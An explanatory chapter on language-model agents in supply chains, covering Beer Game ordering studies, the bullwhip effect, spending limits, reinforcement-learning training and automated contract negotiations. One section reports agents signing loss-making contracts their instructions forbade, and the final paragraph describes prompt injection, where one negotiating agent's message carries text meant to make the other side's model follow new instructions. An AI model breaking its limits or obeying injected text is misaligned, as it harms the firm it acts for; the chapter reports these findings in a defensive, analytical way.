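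Engineers can use model checking on a learning robot without predicting what it will learn. They let the robot in the model choose any action that its fixed limits allow, so a proof holds for every behaviour the robot could learn within those limits. The checker will also find some dangerous sequences that no real robot would learn, and engineers have to rule these out with evidence or add a limit that prevents them. Simulations, by contrast, have to be repeated for each new version of the learned program, because a change in timing may make a previously harmless reach dangerous.

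## Language-model agents placing orders along a supply chain

Firms in a supply chain can disturb each other without sharing space, because each firm's orders are its supplier's demand. Orders often vary more at the factory than at the shop. When language models place the orders, the results can also differ from one run to the next, even if customers buy the same amounts.

### The Beer Game

Researchers often study these decisions with the Beer Game, which Jay Forrester developed in the 1950s to explain puzzling swings in production at General Electric. Its four roles form a chain: retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, every player goes through the same steps:

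1. The player receives the beer that its supplier shipped earlier. The factory receives beer it has made itself.
2. The player ships what the next player down the chain has ordered. If there isn't enough in stock, the missing cases become a backlog, which the player still has to deliver.
3. The player decides how many new cases to order, or to produce in the case of the factory.

In one common version of the game, an order takes one week to reach the supplier, and the delivery takes another two weeks. Each case in stock costs 0.50 a week, and each case of backlog costs 1.00. Customers buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week after that, but only the retailer sees this demand. The players may not talk to each other.

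The delays make it easy to order too much. Suppose the wholesaler is 10 cases short and orders 10 extra. The shortage is still there a week later, so the wholesaler orders another 10, and another 10 the week after. By the time the first 10 arrive, 20 more are on their way to cover a shortage that no longer exists. Agents in the delayed-choice model of factory routing make a similar mistake when they keep correcting an imbalance after it has gone.

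### How forecasts amplify orders

Executives at Procter & Gamble coined the term "bullwhip effect" for the way orders vary more at each step from customer to factory, according to *The Bullwhip Effect*, a chapter by Chen, Drezner and colleagues. They noticed that babies used a fairly constant number of Pampers, while shops' orders fluctuated and wholesalers' orders fluctuated even more. The chapter lists five main causes: forecasting, delivery times, ordering in large batches, inflated orders when buyers expect a shortage, and changing prices.

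The first two are enough to produce the effect, even if everyone follows a sensible rule. Suppose a retailer wants its stock, including cases on order, to cover L weeks of average demand, and calculates that average from the last p weeks. Each week it replaces what it sold and adjusts its stock to the new average. If D_t is demand in week t, its order is

q_t = D_{t−1} + (L/p) (D_{t−1} − D_{t−p−1})

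The term in brackets appears because the newest week enters the average and the oldest one drops out.

With L = 2 and p = 4, a rise in demand from 4 to 8 raises the average by one case in the first week and the target stock by two. The retailer therefore orders 10 cases, 8 to replace what it sold and 2 to build up stock. It does the same for the next three weeks and then orders 8. If the other players apply the same rule to the orders they receive, the jump in demand produces these weekly orders:

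| | Before the jump | First four changed orders | Next four | Next four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Retailer | 4 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Wholesaler | 4 | 13 | 7 | 8 |
| Distributor | 4 | 17.5 | 4 | 8.5 |
| Factory | 4 | 24.25 | −2.75 | 10.75 |

Demand has doubled, but the factory's production order has risen sixfold. The negative order is a request to return beer, which the formula allows at no cost.

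Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, measured the effect for demand that varies randomly from week to week. They compared the variance of orders with the variance of demand, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. In the formula above, the order contains 1 + L/p times the newest demand and −L/p times an old one. Independent variances add up, and multiplying a quantity by a number multiplies its variance by the square of that number. This gives

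Var(q) / Var(D) = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

For L = 2 and p = 4, the ratio is 2.5. Chen and colleagues give this as a lower bound because a retailer may also hold safety stock based on its recent forecast errors, and adjusting that stock makes orders vary more. Michna (2014), in *The Bullwhip Effect in the AR(1) Demand Structure*, obtained an exact equality by assuming that the size of the forecast errors need not be estimated.

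If each of the four players forecasts from the orders it receives, the ratios for the four stages multiply, and the factory's orders have at least 2.5⁴, or about 39, times the variance of customer demand. If all four forecast from customer demand instead, Chen and colleagues show that the delivery times are added together. Replacing L with 8 in the formula gives a ratio of 13, so sharing demand data greatly reduces the amplification but does not eliminate it. Averaging over 20 weeks instead of four reduces the ratio at a single stage to 1.22, but the retailer then takes longer to notice a real change in demand.

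People produce the bullwhip effect even when they don't need to forecast demand. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory Information*, Croson and Donohue (2006) removed the usual operational causes from the game and told all players how likely each level of demand was. Orders still became more variable up the chain. They attribute part of this to players who pay too little attention to cases already on order, like the wholesaler who ordered 30 cases for a shortage of 10.

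### Language models and student teams

In *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues gave each supply-chain role to a language-model agent and compared the results with those of more than 100 undergraduates at Georgia Tech. This earlier version reported a best saving of 67 per cent relative to the students. The current version, an expanded study from 2026, reports 80 per cent and adds an analysis of reliability.

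All four agents in a chain used the same model. Each week, a program gave every agent its stock, backlog, incoming order and latest delivery, and the agent replied with a number of cases. The costs for the 20-week game were:

| Who placed the orders | Without help | Best combination of aids |
|---|---|---|
| Students, average | 3,207 | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11,743 | |
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 2,171 |
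| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 2,080 | 1,063 |
| Small Qwen model | 728 | 652 |

The 80 per cent saving is a reduction from 3,207 to 652. It is not entirely clear which model achieved it, because the main text names Qwen-3 4B but the detailed results for the 20-week game list Qwen2.5 3B Instruct.

Comparing the models with the student average also makes them look better than they are. The researchers excluded one team with a cost of 208,920, and the other 11 had costs between 695.50 and 8,784.50. A few very expensive games pulled up the average, and the median was only 1,735. Seven of the 11 teams had lower costs than GPT-5 mini averaged without help. Against the median, the Qwen model's best result is still an impressive saving of 62 per cent, but GPT-5 mini's is only 8 per cent.

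The aids included a spending limit and an additional agent that had access to data from the whole chain and passed on a selection. Passing on the current week's customer demand reduced costs by 18 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 38 per cent for GPT-4o mini. Passing on a five-week demand history with an analysis of its volatility cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69 per cent, but the more capable models did worse with the history and analysis than with current demand alone. Information on stock and deliveries under way often made the bullwhip effect worse.

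The wording of the instructions also affected costs. When the researchers told the agents to minimise a weighted average of backlog and stock costs instead of total costs, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44 per cent. They call the effect on more advanced models negligible, but in their own results GPT-5 mini's costs rose by 22 per cent, the Qwen model's rose by 70 per cent and Llama 4 Maverick's fell by 15 per cent. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but a firm should probably test even a small change of wording before using it.

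Long and colleagues report that Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 failed even to give their decision in the required format in more than 25 per cent of cases. The orders themselves were not necessarily bad, but four agents place 80 orders in a 20-week game, so at that rate a program would have to handle more than 20 unusable replies per game.

### Thirty identical games

To measure reliability, the researchers ran the game 30 times with each of three models. Each game now covered 25 weeks, and customer demand, the instructions and the starting situation were the same every time.

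| Model | Average cost | Standard deviation | Share of average | Most expensive run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 1,772 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 2,103 | 52% | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 406 | 26% | 2,847 |

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures the typical distance from the average. A firm that tried GPT-5 mini once could easily see a cost of 2,500 or 5,500 and misjudge the model. Low variation does not guarantee low costs. In the 20-week game, GPT-4o mini varied least, by 13 per cent of its average, but its costs were more than twice those of the students. As with the warehouse simulations, 30 runs can miss rare failures.

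The researchers found that differences between repeated runs of the same autonomous agents grow along the supply chain and over time, a pattern they call agent bullwhip. To measure it, they calculate the variance across runs of one role's orders in a given week. Suppose that in week 15 of four identical games, the retailer orders 7, 8, 8 and 9 cases and the wholesaler orders 5, 8, 8 and 11. The variance is 0.5 for the retailer and 4.5 for the wholesaler, so it has grown ninefold in one step up the chain. Growth over time means that the variance for the same role is larger in week 16 than in week 15.

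The classical bullwhip effect concerns how orders vary from week to week within a single run. A conventional program that followed the four-week averaging rule would show a strong classical effect, with the factory's order jumping from 4 to 24.25. But it would place the same orders in every run, so there would be no agent bullwhip. A planner could forecast its swings perfectly by running the program in advance.

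With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders in week 15 hardly differed between runs. The differences were larger for the wholesaler and largest for the distributor and factory, and they grew over the weeks. An agent that happened to order a little more in an early week had different stock levels later, which changed its next decisions and those of its supplier.

### Separating demand from decisions

In a real supply chain, both demand and the agents' decisions vary, so a planner who sees unstable orders cannot immediately tell which is the cause. The researchers separate the two effects with a standard result from probability theory.

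Let m(D) be the average order for a particular path of demand D, taken over many runs. Each actual order is then q = m(D) + x, where x is the run's departure from that average. For any given demand path, x averages zero, so it has no correlation with m(D), and the two variances simply add up:

Var(q) = Var(m(D)) + average over D of Var(q given D)

The first part comes from demand. The second part remains when demand is fixed, and comes from the agents' decisions.

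Suppose a quiet and a busy season are equally likely. An agent orders 8 or 12 cases with equal probability in the quiet season, and 16 or 24 in the busy one. The average orders for the two seasons are 10 and 20, and the variance of these averages, 25, is the part of the total variance due to demand. The variances within the seasons are 4 and 16, and their average, 10, is the part due to the agent's decisions. The two parts add up to 35, which is the variance of the four possible orders.

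The researchers call the growth of the first part up the chain "demand bullwhip" and the growth of the second part "decision bullwhip". They then kept customer demand at 4 cases a week in every run. The orders still differed between runs, and the differences again increased up the chain and over time. This is good evidence that the decisions alone can cause the instability.

### How a small error reaches the factory

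The team explains this growth with a simplified model. Each agent tries to keep its inventory position, which is its stock plus outstanding orders minus backlog, at θ times its weekly forecast f. Usually θ is the delivery time plus one week. The forecast moves a fraction λ of the way towards each new incoming order. In addition, the agent misses its target by a random error ε, which represents the different ways a language model may respond to the same situation. Its order in week t is

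q_t = θ f_t + ε_t − IP_t

where IP_t is the inventory position. That position then rises by the agent's own order and falls by the incoming order d_t:

IP_{t+1} = IP_t + q_t − d_t = θ f_t + ε_t − d_t

Inserting this into the following week's order gives

q_{t+1} = d_t + θ (f_{t+1} − f_t) + ε_{t+1} − ε_t

Each week, the agent passes on the last incoming order, adjusts for the change in its forecast, adds a new error and reverses the previous week's error. If it orders 3 cases too many this week, it orders 3 too few next week, apart from any new error. If the errors are independent and have variance σ², they add 2σ² to the variance of its orders.

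The next agent up the chain treats these errors as changes in demand. One extra case in a single incoming order raises its next order by 1 + θλ cases. It then lowers the orders after that by θλ², θλ²(1 − λ), θλ²(1 − λ)² and so on, as the forecast returns to its old level. The sum of the squares of these effects is

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

This is the factor by which the agent multiplies the variance of independent incoming orders. Chen and colleagues had found a formula of the same form for retailers that forecast in this way. Orders from another agent are not independent, because its errors make them jump up and then down. The rule amplifies rapid changes more than slow ones, so the actual growth at each further stage is at least Γ. If demand is fixed and σ_j² is the error variance of agent j, counted from the retailer, the variance of agent k's orders is at least

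2 (σ_1² Γ^{k−1} + σ_2² Γ^{k−2} + … + σ_k²)

For example, if θ is 3, λ is 0.2 and the error variance is 1 for every agent, then Γ is 2.6. The variance of orders is 2 for the retailer and at least 7.2 for the wholesaler, 20.7 for the distributor and 55.9 for the factory. In a typical run, the factory's order differs from its average by about 7.5 cases or more, although each agent typically misses its own target by only one case.

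Very smooth forecasts do not solve this problem. With λ = 0.01, the lower bound for the part due to demand grows by only 27 per cent over the four stages. But each agent still adds its own errors, and the bound for the part due to decisions rises from 2 at the retailer to 8.8 at the factory.

The model also explains why differences between runs do not shrink over time. All runs start from the same situation, and each week adds new errors while the effects of old ones continue. Those effects fade, so the variance levels off. For the retailer, it is σ² in the first week and 2σ² in every later week. If the differences kept growing in a long game, the growth would need another cause, such as agents making larger errors when they have a backlog.

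These results depend on the assumptions that agents can place negative orders, that delivery times never change, and that errors are independent of demand, of each other and from week to week. The last assumption is especially important, because an agent that always aimed 10 cases too high would order 10 extra once and then behave normally. Four copies of the same language model might also misread similar situations in the same way, so their errors could reinforce each other. The researchers do not claim that language models follow this ordering rule. The ordering model shows how small random errors can grow, but not how large the swings will be with GPT-5 mini.

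### Why asking many times does not help

A common way to make language models more reliable is to ask them the same question several times and take the most frequent answer. The researchers tried this with 10 and with 100 answers for each order, but the runs still differed substantially and contained extreme orders. Using the median answer instead gave similar results.

Suppose an agent with a backlog is equally likely to order 8 or 16 cases. A majority vote among 101 answers is then no more predictable than a single answer. If each answer has a 60 per cent chance of being 8, the vote will choose 8 about 98 per cent of the time. But a 25-week game contains 100 orders. If every order had these odds, at least one vote would produce the less likely quantity in about 87 per cent of games, and later orders in those games would start from a different stock level.

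The researchers conclude that the main problem is the model's ordering policy, not the randomness of individual answers. The models order too much in response to backlogs or fail to count beer already on its way, and 100 answers can all repeat the same mistake. This conclusion seems right but incomplete, because a bad policy without any randomness would produce the same bad result in every run. For results to differ between runs, there must be both a source of small variations and a policy that amplifies them. Voting reduces the variations without changing the policy.

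### A limit on spending

A guardrail can prevent the most damaging orders without changing the language model. In this study, the guardrail was a budget that capped each agent's total spending at twice the total customer demand. Customers buy 184 cases in the 25-week game, so if one unit of money buys one case, each agent can order at most 368. An agent with a backlog can no longer order several hundred cases at once and still have enough budget to order normally for the rest of the game.

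In the 20-week game, the budget reduced costs by 25 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 41 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3 per cent for the Qwen model. For Qwen-3 4B over 25 weeks, however, it cut the average cost by 22 per cent and the highest cost by 45 per cent. The standard deviation fell from 26 to 12 per cent of the average.

The limit worked partly because the designers could calculate the customers' total demand in advance. A real firm would have to estimate it. If demand tripled, agents with a budget for twice the expected amount would run out of money and leave customers without beer. A very high limit would rarely stop an excessive order. The researchers acknowledge this difficulty. A firm could let a person raise the limit when sales data confirm that demand has increased, but this would bring back some of the delay that the agents were supposed to remove.

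### Training on complete games

The team also changed the policy itself by training Qwen-3 4B with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its actions. The method, group relative policy optimisation, works as follows:

1. The current model plays a group of complete games.
2. A program compares each result with the group's average. If three games cost 1,000, 1,400 and 1,800, their scores are about +1.2, 0 and −1.2.
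3. The program adjusts the model to make the decisions with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its original behaviour.

The researchers trained the model on games with random weekly demand, with averages between 5 and 20 cases, then tested it on the usual jump from 4 to 8. One shared model was trained on the experience of all four roles, but in the test each agent again saw only its own situation.

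The results for Qwen-3 4B over 30 games of 25 weeks were:

| Version | Average cost | Standard deviation as share of average | Most expensive run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| With spending limit | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| With shared training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

Training led to clearly lower costs than the spending limit did, but the limit reduced the relative variation just as much. Adding the limit to the trained model improved the results only a little more.

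The researchers then trained a separate model for each role, using only that role's own costs. The variation between runs fell slightly, but extreme orders remained and the average cost was higher than without training. They conclude that coordination requires feedback on the cost of the whole chain.

Their experiment does not quite prove this. It tested rewards based on whole-chain cost and on each agent's own cost, and the main results come from the second kind, which worked better. The successful version therefore also based rewards on each agent's own cost, but it pooled the experience of all roles in one model. The separate models may have failed because each learned from only one role's experience. Either way, independent firms would have to agree to share cost data or a model with their trading partners, which many would probably refuse to do, whereas a spending limit needs no such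 agreement.

### Agents with mixed abilities

Firms in a real supply chain are unlikely to use the same model or upgrade at the same time. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Heterogeneity and Behavioral Biases in Multi-Stage Supply Chains*, tested what happens when one agent is more capable than the others. They used DeepSeek-V3 and ChatGPT-4.1 as the weaker models and DeepSeek-R1 and ChatGPT-5 as the stronger ones, and ran every combination 32 times over 20 weeks.

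When DeepSeek agents shared no information, placing one stronger agent upstream of the retailer lowered costs at that agent's stage but raised the total cost of the chain. Jiang and colleagues see this as self-interest, but it can happen without an agent deliberately harming its partners. For example, a distributor can save money by keeping less stock, then fail to deliver when the wholesaler needs more. A firm that tested only its own agent would record the lower costs at its stage as an improvement. The total cost was lowest when all four agents were strong and shared information.

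Jiang and colleagues also measured the variance of orders with and without information sharing. The table gives medians because a few extreme cases distort the averages. In one of the two human comparison groups, the average variance was 8,434 but the median was about 20.

| Who placed the orders | No information shared | Information shared |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 9.5 |
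| ChatGPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 13.9 | 11.9 |
| People, first group | 20.5 | 17.6 |
| People, second group | 30.9 | 19.8 |

Sharing information reduced the variance significantly for all four language models. Customer demand data also helped the agents in the Georgia Tech comparison, but stock data often did not. The two studies used different models and instructions, so a firm cannot assume that any particular piece of information will help its own agents.

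Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much an agent reduced its order for each case in stock and for each case already on the way. A consistent planner would reduce its order equally for both. In every condition, the weaker and stronger models both reduced it less for cases on the way, a mistake people also make.

The attitude to risk that agents are told to adopt can also matter. In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2025), agents played cautious, neutral or risk-seeking managers. The cautious agents built up large safety stocks and produced the strongest bullwhip effect, while the neutral ones produced the weakest. A manager who tells every agent to avoid running out of stock above all else may therefore make the factory's orders much less stable.

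### Beyond four players and one product

The models in these experiments range from small ones that a firm could run itself to commercial ones such as GPT-5 mini and ChatGPT-5. Newer models are now available and may order more sensibly. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini reduced average costs by 70 per cent, but GPT-5 mini's results still varied widely between runs, so a newer model needs its own repeated tests.

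The Beer Game also leaves out much of what makes real supply chains difficult. It has one product and one supplier at each stage, with no production limit, late trucks or spoiled goods. Prices are fixed, so the agents do not bargain over them. There are no promotions, minimum order sizes or extra orders placed to secure a larger share of scarce goods, all of which are among the classical causes of the bullwhip effect. In a real supply chain, a human planner could phone a supplier about a strange order, but the rules of the game forbid this.

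A real wholesaler usually serves many shops, which could make decision bullwhip weaker or stronger. If 100 shops make independent errors, each with a standard deviation of one case, the errors partly cancel and the combined order has a standard deviation of only 10 cases. But if all the shops use the same language model and misread a holiday week in the same way, the combined error could be 100 cases. The four-role experiments cannot show which is more likely because they have only one retailer.

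Before giving agents control of its orders, a firm could replay a past year's sales many times with the same starting stock and record every agent's orders in each run, including the most expensive one. It could also give a single agent the same situation repeatedly, without letting its answers affect the chain. If the answers differ widely, the problem starts with that agent. If they are nearly the same but the factory's orders still vary widely between runs of the full simulation, the chain is amplifying small differences. The firm should then look at delivery times, shared information and limits on orders.

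## Language-model agents bargaining over supply contracts

The Beer Game's agents choose quantities at fixed prices, but real buyers and suppliers also bargain over prices and terms. The machines on the DaimlerChrysler line belonged to one firm, and there was little benefit in a false bid. A buyer and a supplier have partly opposed interests, because a lower price saves the buyer money at the supplier's expense. Each firm can test its own negotiating agent, but the deal also depends on the other firm's agent.

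### Walmart's automated negotiations

A large retailer has thousands of small suppliers and too few buyers to negotiate with each of them. Walmart gave some of this work to a chatbot from the company Pactum, according to Fortune (2021). Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reports that the contracts were small and covered equipment that Walmart uses itself rather than sells. Walmart gave the chatbot its budget and needs, and the chatbot then discussed prices, discounts and payment terms with the suppliers' human representatives, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot*.

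Remko Van Hoek and colleagues described Walmart's pilot of a negotiating chatbot in *Harvard Business Review* in 2022, and Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023) summarises their results. Walmart invited 100 small suppliers and hoped to reach agreement with 20 per cent of them. The chatbot reached agreement with 64 per cent, in an average of 11 days. Walmart saved 1.5 per cent on the spending it negotiated, and its payment terms lengthened to an average of 35 days.

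Walmart later extended the system to the United States, Chile and South Africa, according to the supply chain association ASCM, which reports a newer agreement rate of 68 per cent and savings of 3 per cent. Those figures also appear in Pactum's announcements, so they are weaker evidence than an independent count. According to Fox Business, about 75 per cent of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator, and it closed deals in days rather than weeks. None of these accounts compares its savings with those of human buyers. For small suppliers, however, the realistic alternative was often no negotiation at all, so even a modest saving was a gain.

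The pilot's chatbot followed a script and could agree only to terms within limits Walmart set. Walmart could therefore work out the worst contract the chatbot might sign, although it could not predict which suppliers would accept. A language-model agent that writes its own arguments and offers has no such limits unless somebody adds them.

Published accounts differ on how much freedom Pactum's current product has. Human Progress reports that its language models analyse purchase requests but do not write new clauses. Pactum's website describes language-model agents. The company's *Capture savings* adds that customers set rules and thresholds before launch, and anything outside them goes to a person. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics, reports that Walmart's system settles replenishment terms for some low-margin goods without human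 approval, while at the shipping company Maersk a person approves the final agreement.

### Alternating offers and patience

Economists usually analyse this kind of bargaining with a model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. Two parties take turns proposing how to divide a gain. The responder either accepts or makes a counteroffer in the next round. Delay reduces the value of a deal, so to a party with patience d, a dollar agreed one round later is worth d dollars now.

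Let x be the share that party 1 gets when it proposes, and y the share that party 2 gets when it proposes. Party 1 has to offer party 2 only as much as party 2 could gain by waiting one round, so 1 − x = d2 × y. By the same reasoning, 1 − y = d1 × x. Inserting y from the second equation into the first gives the first proposer's share:

x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 d2)

If both agents have a patience of 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.1 / 0.19, or 53 per cent. The responder accepts the remaining 47 per cent because getting 53 per cent one round later would be worth no more to it. If the responder's patience is only 0.8, the first proposer gets 0.2 / 0.28, or 71 per cent. A small difference in patience therefore changes the split considerably, although in theory both deals close in the first round.

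### What private information adds

In Rubinstein's model, each party can calculate what the other will accept. In practice, a buyer usually knows more than its supplier about demand for the product. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, use a supply contract where the buyer has this advantage. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. Demand has a standard deviation of 10 units and a mean of either 80 or 40, and only the buyer knows which. The contract fixes a quantity and a total payment.

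Unsold units are worthless, so the most profitable orders are 80 and 40 units. The expected joint profit is about $2,161 with high demand and $961 with low demand.

If the two firms would split the joint profit equally, a buyer with high demand earns about $1,080 by being honest. If it pretends that demand is low, it gets 40 units for about $1,680, sells nearly all of them and earns about $720, which is less than it would earn by being honest. But if the seller is strong enough to take 90 per cent of the joint profit, the buyer earns only $216 by being honest and $335 by lying. With these numbers, lying is more profitable whenever the buyer's share would be below about 20 per cent.

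The seller can protect itself by offering the low-demand buyer only 30 units, again keeping 90 per cent of the joint profit. The same lie would then earn $135, less than $216. But a buyer with truly low demand now gets too few units, and the joint profit falls from $961 to about $850. Private information can therefore reduce the joint gain even when both parties reason perfectly. A buyer with low demand may also reject an early offer to show that its claim is true, which causes delay.

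### 9,840 negotiations between language models

Liang and Xu tested nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in 9,840 negotiations. In each negotiation, two agents had up to ten rounds to exchange messages and formal offers, and earned nothing if they failed to agree. Their instructions included the profit formulas, the two possible demand levels, both parties' patience and a rule to reject any contract that would lose money, but no strategy.

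The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's and the seller correctly revises its estimate of demand after every move by the buyer. A buyer that makes the first offer reveals its demand, and the seller accepts in round one. If the seller opens, a buyer with high demand accepts immediately, and a buyer with low demand makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in round two. Each side opens equally often, and high and low demand are equally common, so the average is 1.25 rounds.

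The main results come from 2,160 negotiations in which each model bargained with a copy of itself:

| Models | Agreements | Rounds | Share of possible joint profit | Share after deducting for delay | Loss-making contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest tier | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Middle tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Weakest tier | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
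| All nine | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% | 6.5% |
| Equilibrium | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% |

The agents nearly always agreed, but they took more than twice as many rounds as the benchmark. Many of the extra rounds seem to come from the sellers' opening offers. When buyers opened, they asked for an average of 77.8 units if demand was high and 41.6 if it was low, close to the ideal quantities. When sellers opened, they proposed an average of 60.5 units, about halfway between the two. An order of 60 units loses roughly $366 of joint profit in either case, so the buyer has a good reason to make a counteroffer.

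Delay cost between 21 and 34 per cent of the possible joint profit, depending on the parties' patience. Failed deals and poor terms brought the total shortfall to between 25 and 39 per cent. Delay also cancelled out the advantage of the strongest models, which found better contracts but took longer. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which took 3.75 rounds on average, kept only 50.8 per cent after the deduction for delay, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the weakest tier, kept 79.3 per cent.

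This cost depends entirely on the patience figures in the instructions. Two programs can exchange an offer and a reply in seconds, so three rounds would cost a real firm almost nothing. Liang and Xu therefore treat the deduction as a stress test. It would be realistic if, for example, a manager had to approve every counteroffer and took a day each time.

### Contracts that lose money

The loss-making contracts matter more, because they are harmful however quickly the agents agree to them. Agents accepted them even though their instructions forbade it, at a rate of 36.2 per cent for GPT-4o mini, 20.0 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B and only 2.9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the three, only Gemini can work through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers, which may explain its lower rate. But the other two are also the oldest models in the test, so their age could be the cause instead.

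In 79 per cent of the cases, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn, and in the rest the seller accepted less than its costs. The seller can check a deal with a single multiplication, but the buyer has to allow for unsold stock. Suppose a buyer with high demand considers buying 80 units for $4,700. Selling all 80 at $60 each would bring in $4,800, a profit of $100. But the buyer will sell only about 76 units on average, which brings in $4,561 and leaves a loss of $139.

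The strongest models agreed to no loss-making contracts in 720 negotiations with their own copies, though the true rate could be as high as about 0.4 per cent. When the strongest models from different providers bargained with each other, Liang and Xu found three loss-making contracts in 1,440 negotiations, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

### Why testing one agent does not predict the deal

How the buyer and seller split the profit depends heavily on which models are bargaining. The table shows the buyer's average share when the strongest model from each provider buys from a copy of itself or one of the others. The figure for Qwen3-Max buying from GPT-5.2 is calculated from Liang and Xu's averages.

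| Buyer | Seller GPT-5.2 | Seller Gemini 3 Pro | Seller Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 43% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 54% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 61% | 91% |

A firm that tested GPT-5.2 as a buyer against a copy of itself would expect 38 per cent of the profit, but would get 66 per cent from a supplier that used Qwen3-Max. The figures differ because the result of a test against a copy depends on how well the model sells as well as how well it buys. Gemini 3 Pro got a nearly even 54 per cent as a buyer against its copy because it is strong in both roles, but two weak agents could produce the same figure. Qwen3-Max got 91 per cent in the same test, partly because it concedes so much as a seller.

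Liang and Xu rank Gemini 3 Pro as the strongest in deals between providers, with an average of 67 per cent as a buyer, compared with 60 per cent for Qwen3-Max. This comparison is unfair to Qwen3-Max as a buyer because Qwen3-Max was the weakest seller, and only Gemini's average includes purchases from it. Qwen3-Max got the largest share against each seller in the table.

All nine results can also be reproduced to within three percentage points by assigning each model one fixed strength as a buyer and another as a seller, then adding the buyer's strength to the seller's. A firm could therefore learn a lot by testing its agent against several other models in both roles. It still could not predict a particular deal without knowing which model the supplier uses, and the supplier may replace that model without notice.

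Among models from the same provider, capability helps predict how the profit will be split. GPT-5.2 kept 65 per cent of the profit when it sold to the weaker GPT-5 mini, which kept only 48 per cent when the roles were reversed. GPT-5.2 held out for longer, which raised the seller's average profit from $680 to $931.

### Patience as an instruction

Language-model agents get a larger share when they are more patient, as theory predicts, but the effect is weaker. All nine models divided the gains more evenly than the equilibrium does. When the buyer's patience was 0.4 and the seller's 0.9, the buyer got 40 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent in equilibrium. With the patience values reversed, the buyer got 71 per cent instead of 91.

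Patience accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation in the buyer's share. Liang and Xu attribute 90 per cent of the explained variation to it, but the four factors in their calculation explain only about 15 per cent of the total. The rest includes differences between providers, which the calculation left out, and between repeated runs, which also made the Beer Game's orders unstable.

The patience stated in an agent's instructions can differ from the firm's real patience. In Rubinstein's model, a responder with a patience of 0.8 would raise its share against a proposer with a patience of 0.9 from 29 to 47 per cent by appearing to have a patience of 0.9 too. The experiments partly support this tactic. When the seller's real patience was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers when their instructions gave it as 0.9.

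Buyers with a real patience of 0.9 often did better when their instructions understated it. When the instructions said 0.7, GPT-4o mini earned an average of $278 more per deal and GPT-5 mini $234 more. Understating patience should weaken a negotiator, so these gains probably reflect how these particular models behave. The gains may also be somewhat overstated, because Liang and Xu used the same data to pick the best of three settings and to measure its gain.

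In these comparisons, only one firm adjusted its instructions, and both agents knew the other's stated patience. If both firms exaggerate their patience, each firm's setting changes the other's test results. A buyer could find the best setting in simulation, then lose the advantage when the supplier changes one number in its own instructions.

### A competition between instructions

Liang and Xu gave different models the same basic instructions, whereas Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which people wrote different instructions for the same model, GPT-4o mini. Every agent negotiated with every other in three tasks. One was the sale of a chair, where one side's gain was the other's loss. The other two, a lease and a job offer, covered several issues, so both sides could gain by conceding on the issues that mattered less to them.

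The 2025 version covers about 120,000 negotiations between agents from 253 participants. The expanded study covers 182,812 negotiations (Liang and Xu) and appeared in *PNAS* in 2026 (MIT Sloan, 2026).

Another language model rated how much warmth and dominance each set of instructions called for. Warm agents reached agreement more often, and on the lease and job tasks they earned more points overall. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less and dominant agents earned more. For example, if a warm agent reaches a deal in 90 per cent of its negotiations and earns 45 points per deal, it averages 40.5 points per negotiation. A dominant agent that reaches a deal in only 60 per cent but earns 55 points per deal averages 33, yet it would look better in a report that lists only signed contracts.

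Warmth was not assigned at random, so warm instructions may have been better in other ways too. The effect may also depend on whether agents can exchange messages. When Liang and Xu removed the messages and allowed only numerical offers, the agreement rate fell slightly, from 98.9 to 96.4 per cent. The differences between providers persisted, so some of an agent's bargaining style comes through in its offers.

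Vaccaro and colleagues also found tactics that theories of human negotiation do not cover. One is prompt injection, in which an agent's message contains text meant to make the other side's model follow new instructions. Because a supplier's message can contain such an attack, firms have a strong reason to keep their limits in a separate program.

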